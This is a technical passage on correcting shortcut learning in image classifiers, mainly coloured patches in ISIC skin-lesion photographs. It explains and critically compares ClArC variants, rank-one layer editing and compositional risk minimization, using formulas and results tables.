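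Dreyer and colleagues measured the problem by adding artifacts to images and recording how the activations changed. In a VGG16 network, correlation-based directions had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change, while directions from linear classifiers and other regression methods stayed below 0.6. For an artifact that is either present or absent, the correlation-based direction amounts to the difference between the average activations with and without it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) corrected three networks for artifacts including ISIC's real colored patches, and correlation-based directions generally reduced the networks' sensitivity to the artifacts most.

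The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no further training. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces each image's activations a with

$$a'=a-\bigl[v\cdot(a-\bar a_{\text{no patch}})\bigr]\,v.$$

If unpatched lesions average 1 along v and patched lesions average 6, the correction sets every image's value to 1. The later layers then treat every lesion as unpatched. They have already learned to tell benign from malignant unpatched lesions, so no retraining is necessary when only one group is empty.

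The augmentative version, A-ClArC, instead gives images the activation value of a patched lesion. The original network would classify most of these images as benign, so A-ClArC retrains the later layers with the correct labels. This fills the "malignant with patch" group with altered activations rather than edited photographs.

Neither version works when two groups are empty, as in the COVID-19 collections where each class has its own source. No class there has images both with and without the artifact, so the direction would include the disease as well as the artifact. Delzer and Bender mention that counterfactual knowledge distillation can still work in this case. This method edits an image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the diagnosis has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

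### When useful features lie along the same direction

P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network needs is at right angles to v. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on the 2019 ISIC data by removing the directions of colored patches, skin markings and bright reflections together. The table gives percent accuracy on images without any of these artifacts. R-ClArC, the paper's own variant, applies the correction only to some images.

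| Network | Original | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

P-ClArC should have left these images almost unchanged, but accuracy fell by 16 to 34 points. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score fell from 82.0 to 8.5 percent. If that score is an average over the eight diagnoses, a network would get the same score by calling every image an ordinary mole in a test set that is 51.5 percent moles. The corrected network probably did this, and so would have missed every cancer.

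The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from removing the patch direction alone. On artificial bird pictures, accuracy fell further as the team removed more directions.

For the reflections, Bareeva and colleagues could see what else a direction contained. Images with pale skin or white spots had high values along it even without a reflection, and those features may matter for a diagnosis. The direction also matched the artifact only partly. Its cosine similarity with the actual change in activations was 0.47 when the team estimated it from existing ISIC images and 0.62 when they used pairs of images with and without an added reflection. Removing a direction with cosine similarity c leaves

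$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

of the artifact's original length, which is 88 percent for the lower value and 79 percent for the higher one. A single projection can therefore miss most of an artifact and still damage other features.

As with RR-ClArC, the direction for the colored patches can also include other features of SONIC images and real signs of a harmless mole. Pairs of images that differ only in a pasted patch should give a cleaner estimate.

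R-ClArC limits the damage by running the network as usual before deciding whether to correct it. In its strictest form, it applies the correction only if the network predicts a class associated with the artifact and a separate detector finds that artifact in the image. An image of a cancer with a patch would meet both conditions if the network classified the cancer as a mole.

In its test with added artifacts, the team used reflections, not patches. With a reflection in every image, the strictest form of the correction raised accuracy from 57.9 to 63.0 percent for EfficientNet-B0 and from 20.1 to 27.4 percent for VGG16, and barely changed it for ResNet18. Correcting every image raised VGG16's accuracy much more, to 56.8 percent, probably because the conditions often failed to trigger the correction when it was needed.

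### Rewriting a layer with ten cleaned images

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits a network's weights one layer at a time. Its ISIC experiment used ten benign images that each contained a patch. The team covered each patch by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph, then paired each cleaned image with its original.

A layer multiplies its input k by a table of weights W. Let k\* be the input that the layer receives from the patched image. The edit changes W so that k\* produces roughly the output that the layer gives for the cleaned image:

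$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^{*})^{\top}.$$

C summarizes the inputs that the layer usually receives, and the computer finds the vector Λ by optimization. For any other input k, the output changes by

$$(W'-W)\,k=\Lambda\,\bigl(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k\bigr).$$

The number in parentheses is near zero for inputs that have little in common with k\*, so the edit has little effect on their outputs. The edit is called "rank-one" because all the rows of the change to W are multiples of the same vector.

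The best layer to edit varies between networks. To find it, the method gradually changes the patched image into the cleaned one and scores each layer by how much it contributes to the change in the prediction. It edits the highest-scoring layer, then scores the layers again and may choose a different one. It stops when the two images get similar predictions or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit (5 percent on ISIC). In tests on networks of the type used for ISIC, the best layer was always among the three highest-scoring of twelve, but it ranked first only half the time.

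The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning of the last convolutional layer and with A-ClArC. Accuracies are in percent, and the gap is the difference between images with and without a patch.

| Method | Cleaned images | Overall | Without patch | With patch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
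| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Rank-one edit, last layer only | 10 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Rank-one edit, layer chosen each time | 10 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

With half as many cleaned images, the new method reduced the gap more than fine-tuning or A-ClArC did and barely changed accuracy on unpatched images. Every figure is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test images per set. If the two sets show different lesions, each gap has a standard error of about 5 points. The reduction in the gap from 26.0 to 1.5 points is then clear, but the difference between 1.5 and A-ClArC's 5.0 is not.

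The gap closed because accuracy on patched moles fell by 25 points. Some drop is desirable, since the original network relied on the patch to classify many of these moles correctly. But if the unpatched set consists of ordinary benign lesions, the gap shouldn't necessarily be near zero, because patched moles seem easier to classify even without the patch. The edit may therefore have also suppressed valid signs of a harmless mole.

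The team didn't test the edit on images that show both a cancer and a patch. The edit should affect these images if a patch produces similar inputs to the layer regardless of the lesion beside it. But all ten pairs show moles, and the team edited with the whole image instead of only the area of the patch, so k\* also reflects the mole and the surrounding skin.

Waterbirds allows a more direct test because it has images in all four groups. Editing with ten cleaned images raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9 to 69.2 percent. The same comparison reports only 63.6 percent for Group DRO, far below the 91.4 percent that Sagawa and colleagues obtained, so the comparison is weak evidence that editing works better than training on all four groups.

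## Inferring the missing group from the observed ones

The three ISIC groups with images show what malignant lesions look like and what patches look like. In principle, that could be enough to infer what a malignant lesion with a patch looks like. Mahajan and colleagues developed compositional risk minimization (CRM) to make this inference. It needs no edited images, but it relies on an assumption about how the diagnosis and the artifact combine in an image.

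### Adding and subtracting log densities

Let p(x | y, a) be the density of images x with diagnosis y and patch status a, which is high for images that are typical of the group. The assumption is that this density has the form

$$p(x\mid y,a)=\frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\exp\bigl(-D(x,y)-A(x,a)\bigr).$$

Mahajan and colleagues call this an additive energy distribution. The energy D(x, y) is low when the image fits the diagnosis, and A(x, a) is low when the image fits the patch status. Z(y, a) scales the density so that the total probability is one. Both energies can be complicated functions of the whole image, but neither may depend on both the diagnosis and the patch status.

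Taking logarithms of all four densities and combining them gives

$$\begin{aligned}\log p(x\mid \text{malignant, patch})={}&\log p(x\mid \text{malignant, no patch})\\&+\log p(x\mid \text{benign, patch})\\&-\log p(x\mid \text{benign, no patch})+c.\end{aligned}$$

The two added terms contain all four energies: malignant, no patch, benign and patch. Subtracting the last group removes "benign" and "no patch", leaving the energies for "malignant" and "patch". The constant c doesn't depend on the image, and its value is fixed because the total probability must be one.

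Subtracting a log density means dividing by the density. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this operation as favoring points that are likely under one distribution and unlikely under another. Dividing the density of patched moles by that of unpatched ones isolates how patched images differ, and the formula then applies that difference to malignant lesions. Group DRO only averages the observed groups, so it can't produce a density that is high where all the observed groups' densities are low.

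The earlier example with points in a plane satisfies the assumption exactly. The squared distance to a group's center splits into a horizontal part, which depends on the diagnosis, and a vertical part, which depends on the patch. At the center of the missing group, (−1, −1), the values are:

| Group | Squared distance to its center | Log density, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant without patch | 4 | −2 |
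| Benign with patch | 4 | −2 |
| Benign without patch | 8 | −4 |
| Malignant with patch, inferred | – | −2 − 2 + 4 = 0 |

The correct value is zero, because the distance from a center to itself is zero. When all four groups are weighted equally, the inferred density gives a malignancy probability of 0.88 at this point, whether the artifact is faint or clear. The probability would be the same if the fourth group had images. Weighting only the three observed groups equally gave at most 0.47.

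### When three groups are enough

Mahajan and colleagues describe which groups can be inferred by writing each group as a list of zeros and ones, σ(z). A new group z′ belongs to the discrete affine hull of the observed groups if

$$\sigma(z')=\sum_{z\ \text{observed}}\alpha_z\,\sigma(z),\qquad \sum_z\alpha_z=1.$$

The weights α can be negative. For the ISIC lesions, weights of 1, 1 and −1 produce the missing group:

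| Weight × group | Benign | Malignant | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 × malignant without patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 × benign with patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 × benign without patch | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum: malignant with patch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an additive model has the right density for every observed group, it provably also has the right density for every group in the hull.

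The result changes if every benign lesion has a patch and no malignant lesion does. Weighting the two observed groups by α and 1 − α gives (α, 1 − α, α, 1 − α). A malignant lesion with a patch is (0, 1, 1, 0), and matching it would require α to be both 0 and 1. The hull therefore contains no groups other than the two observed ones. The COVID-19 collections where each class has its own source have the same structure.

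If we add any function of the image to the "benign" energy and subtract it from the "patch" energy, the density of benign lesions with a patch stays the same, but the density of malignant lesions with a patch can become almost anything. Images of benign lesions without a patch would rule out this change, because their density depends on the "benign" energy but not on the "patch" energy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, describe a bird classification dataset in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. A dataset for classifying backgrounds would have the same images and numerical labels, so these don't show which task the developer meant.

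With more diagnoses, the hull is easy to find by linking any two observed groups that share a diagnosis or a patch status. The hull contains every combination of the diagnoses and patch statuses in a linked set. The 2019 ISIC data have eight diagnoses, each with or without a patch, which makes 16 groups. If patches occur only beside ordinary moles, nine of these groups have images, namely the eight without patches and the moles with patches. All nine are linked, because the eight share a patch status and the patched moles share a diagnosis with the unpatched ones. The other seven diagnoses with patches could then be inferred.

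The same idea extends to several artifacts. A diagnosis and four artifacts, each with two possible values, form 32 groups, but six can be enough: benign and malignant lesions without artifacts, and benign lesions with each artifact alone. In simulations with seven to nine two-valued attributes, CRM needed only about 10 percent of the groups to come within 10 points of the accuracy it reached with all of them. The simulated data were additive by design, so these results don't test whether the additivity assumption holds in real data.

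### How compositional risk minimization works

Estimating the density of whole photographs is very difficult, and computing Z is usually impossible. CRM avoids both by training a classifier, in four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the group of each image, meaning its diagnosis and patch status together. For ISIC, the last layer returns four energies: two for the diagnoses and two for the patch statuses.
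2. Use the training images to calculate an offset for every group, including the empty one.
3. For a new image, calculate the probabilities of all four groups, treating the groups as equally common.
4. Add the probabilities of "malignant with patch" and "malignant without patch".

In step 1, the probability of a group z = (y, a) is

$$P(z\mid x)=\frac{\exp\bigl(-E(x,z)+\log p(z)-B(z)\bigr)}{\sum_{z'\ \text{observed}}\exp\bigl(-E(x,z')+\log p(z')-B(z')\bigr)},$$

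where E(x, z) = D(x, y) + A(x, a), p(z) is the group's share of the training set, and B(z) is a learned offset that does the job of log Z. Training can't learn this offset for a group without images. Step 2 therefore replaces all the offsets with

$$B^{*}(z)=\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\bigl(-E(x_i,z)\bigr)}{\sum_{z'\ \text{observed}}\exp\bigl(-E(x_i,z')+\log p(z')-B(z')\bigr)}.$$

This is a form of importance weighting. The denominator measures how common images like x_i are in the training set, which lets a sample of the observed groups stand in for a sample of the missing one.

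Joint prediction removes most of the benefit of using the patch for the diagnosis. For the slightly suspicious mole in the earlier example, using the patch as proof of a benign lesion lowered the ERM loss from 0.22 to almost zero. In CRM, the network has to recognize the patch anyway. If the patch energies favor "patch" by 10 log units, and group shares and offsets are left out for simplicity, using the patch as proof lowers the loss only from about 0.00006 to 0.00005.

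The diagnosis energies might still react to a patch, because no training image penalizes this. The new offsets can correct part of the reaction. Let O(x) be the odds of malignancy from the diagnosis energies alone. If the network recognizes patches with near certainty, the formulas above reduce, for a lesion with a patch, to

$$\text{final log-odds}=\log O(x)-\log\bigl(\text{average of } O \text{ over the patched moles in training}\bigr).$$

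CRM thus compares a patched lesion with the patched moles. If a patch lowers the log-odds of malignancy by 5 for every lesion, it also lowers them by 5 for the patched training moles, so the subtraction cancels the effect. An effect that varies between lesions would cancel only partly. Neither discarding the patched images nor painting over the patches makes this correction.

### Comparison with logit adjustment

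Mahajan and colleagues compared CRM with two methods that adjust a network's class scores, or logits, for group frequencies. Logit correction uses the frequency of each combination of label and attribute, and supervised logit adjustment uses the frequency of each label among images with the same attribute. Such methods usually add the logarithm of the frequency to the class score during training and leave it out during testing.

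An empty group has a frequency of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For a benign lesion with a patch, the training loss is then

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_{\text{benign}}}\cdot 1}{e^{f_{\text{benign}}}\cdot 1+e^{f_{\text{malignant}}}\cdot 0}=0,$$

whatever the class scores f are. The patched images have no influence on training, as if the developer had discarded them. Programs often replace the zero with a tiny number to avoid an error, which has nearly the same effect.

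The table shows average worst-group accuracy, in percent, from the earlier experiments in which one group was deleted. The results in the last column use the offsets learned in step 1 instead of newly calculated ones.

| Dataset | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment | CRM | CRM with learned offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 55.7 |
| CelebA | 57.4 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 58.9 |
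| MetaShift | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 58.7 |

ERM and Group DRO stayed below 68 percent on all three. One version of the paper reports 75.3 for supervised logit adjustment on Waterbirds, but the results for the individual deleted groups average 77.3.

CRM leads by 1.4 points on Waterbirds, about the size of the standard errors, so the two methods may be equally good there. It leads clearly on CelebA, by 24 points, and on MetaShift, by 5. CRM has no such advantage when every group has images. In that setting, it reached 74.7 percent on MetaShift, while both logit methods reached 80.0.

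The experiments that leave out waterbirds on land or blond men are the closest to the ISIC pattern. In the other two rows, CRM did not outperform the other methods.

| Deleted group | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 79.0 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| Blond men | 55.3 | 54.7 | 88.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 72.0 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Indoor cats | 74.3 | 67.3 | 73.3 |

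The result for blond men is the most encouraging for ISIC. Part of the gain came from a trade-off with average accuracy, which was 91.3 percent with CRM and 95.0 percent with logit correction. But the mean accuracy of the four groups was higher with CRM, at 91.0 percent against 85.3, so the trade-off doesn't explain the whole gain.

Most of CRM's lead seems to come from the offsets. With the learned offsets, its accuracy on CelebA was about the same as that of the logit methods, although the training procedure and the assumed group frequencies were unchanged. The offsets are one number per group and in effect set separate thresholds for images with and without the artifact. The threshold for images with it may have been badly wrong before the correction.

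The results also depend on the assumption that all groups are equally common. When the team used the actual group frequencies in the CelebA test set, average accuracy rose from 91.1 to 94.3 percent, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8 to 34.1 percent. Equal frequencies mean that half of all lesions are malignant, which is far from true in most clinics. With the group frequencies of the hypothetical clinic described earlier, where 11.7 percent of lesions are malignant, the malignancy probability at the missing center in the plane example drops from 0.88 to 0.49. A clinic that wants realistic probabilities would therefore need a lower threshold to keep the same sensitivity.

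In another test, the team added eyeglasses, hats and earrings to the CelebA attributes, making 32 groups, and deleted one group at a time. CRM's worst-group accuracy was 63.2 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for logit correction, the best of the other methods. CRM learns one energy per attribute value, whereas the other methods treated each combination of the four non-label attributes as a separate value. CRM could be useful for skin images, which often contain several kinds of artifact.

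### Does the assumption fit the ISIC lesions?

Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM on photographs and text, and nobody seems to have published a test on medical images. Any prediction about whether it would work on ISIC therefore has to rest on the assumption behind it and on what researchers know about the archive.

The additive part of the assumption fits well, since it holds if each attribute controls its own pixels. A patch lies beside the lesion, so the diagnosis could determine the lesion's pixels and the patch status could determine the pixels next to it. Pasting a patch onto a photograph produces this kind of image, as long as the patch doesn't cover the lesion.

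The real patched images probably violate this separation, because nearly all of them come from the SONIC study. The "patch" energy would then also represent the patients' age, the camera and the scale. The sum of the "patch" and "malignant" energies would describe a melanoma in a child, photographed with SONIC's equipment, although a clinic is far more likely to see an adult with a patch.

The plane example shows which error this could cause. Let the artifact be easy to recognize, and let the patched moles look more clearly benign than other moles, with their center at 2 on the horizontal axis instead of 1. The inferred center for malignant lesions with a patch is then

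$$-1+2-1=0$$

instead of −1. CRM treats the shift as an effect of the patch that applies to cancers too. These are the malignancy probabilities for adult lesions in a clinic where a patch changes nothing else:

| Lesion with a patch | Correct probability | CRM with SONIC-like moles |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult melanoma, at −1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Typical adult mole, at 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

If SONIC moles are easier to recognize as benign, as earlier evidence suggests, CRM would tend to cause false alarms rather than the missed cancers caused by the original shortcut. False alarms are usually less dangerous, but half of all typical moles could end up near the threshold.

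The theory also assumes that the classifier in step 1 is exactly right for every possible image. In the plane example with a clear artifact and equally common groups, a perfect classifier would give a point at the missing center, before any shift, a probability of about 1 in 9 million for "malignant without patch" and 1 in 66 million for "benign without patch". The diagnosis energies depend on the ratio of these probabilities, which is about 7. Nobody could measure such a ratio directly from an ordinary training set, so the network has to apply what it learned from unpatched lesions to patched ones, as it does when the developer discards the patched images.

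The offsets could still make CRM better than discarding. Even after Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of their training images, pasting a patch into an image lowered the classifier's predicted malignancy for nearly all cancers. That consistent direction suggests much of the effect is common to all lesions, which is the part CRM can cancel. However, the average odds of the patched moles depend mostly on the few that look suspicious. If SONIC has very few of these, or the network misclassifies them, the correction will be unreliable.

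A test would need only the existing archive. CRM requires a patch label for every training image, which Mahajan and colleagues name as its main limitation, but several teams have already detected the ISIC patches automatically. The trained network could then classify the same cancers with and without a pasted patch. It could also classify unpatched adult moles after a patch is pasted in, to check for the expected false alarms.

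Some artifacts don't fit the assumption even with ideal data. A chest drain changes how a collapsed lung itself looks on an X-ray, but it has no such effect in a patient without a collapsed lung. The appearance of the lungs therefore depends on the combination of diagnosis and drain, which separate energies for each can't represent.

### Other methods for unseen combinations

When two groups are empty, a method needs information from outside the dataset. Liu and colleagues get it from the superclass, a broader category that contains all the labels, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. Their method, SupER, uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the regions that correspond to the word "bird". It separates the network's internal features that respond to these regions from those that respond to the rest of the image, and uses only the first set to classify new images.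 The training images need no group labels.

For skin images, the superclass might be "skin lesion". SupER would then depend on how well CLIP locates a lesion and wouldn't remove differences within the lesion, such as those between children's and adults' moles.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of images that differ only in the artifact, such as the same bird on land and on water. These pairs often make up less than 3 percent of the training data. Each training iteration begins with a corrective update to make the network's internal evidence for each class similar within a pair, while keeping pairs from different classes apart. An ordinary update on the training images follows. If the network's predictions disagree within too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary update to a fixed fraction of the corrective one.

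The team tested this on datasets including a version of Waterbirds with two empty groups. For ISIC, a developer could pair melanoma images with copies that have a patch pasted in. This would directly train the network to ignore patches beside cancers, which masks on benign images can't do. The patches and their edges would need to vary, as in other uses of pasted patches.

*Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) also uses observed combinations to build a visual reference for an unseen attribute-object pair. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different conditions, one version of this reference was closer to real images of the unseen pairs than a text description was, by an average of 0.25 in cosine similarity.

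Medical studies of unseen combinations have mostly looked at attributes other than artifacts. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, combined 106 datasets and found that multimodal models can handle new combinations of imaging method, body part and task. In *CrossMed* (2025), classification accuracy on such a combination was 83.2 percent when the training data included combinations that shared two of its three elements, and 48.7 percent when they shared at most one. But accuracy was 58.1 percent in a test where none of the elements had occurred in training, so the amount of overlap can't be the only influence.

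*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) presents a model that generates chest X-rays for combinations of age, sex and race missing from the training data. Classifiers trained with its images generally had a higher AUC than those trained with images from an earlier generator, RoentGen-v2, and the median gain was positive for all ten demographic groups in both test collections. Generating images of a diagnosis with an artifact it never appears with in the training data would be a similar task. Unlike a patient's age or sex, an artifact such as a patch or a drain can also be pasted into an existing image, so researchers could compare the generated images with edited ones.
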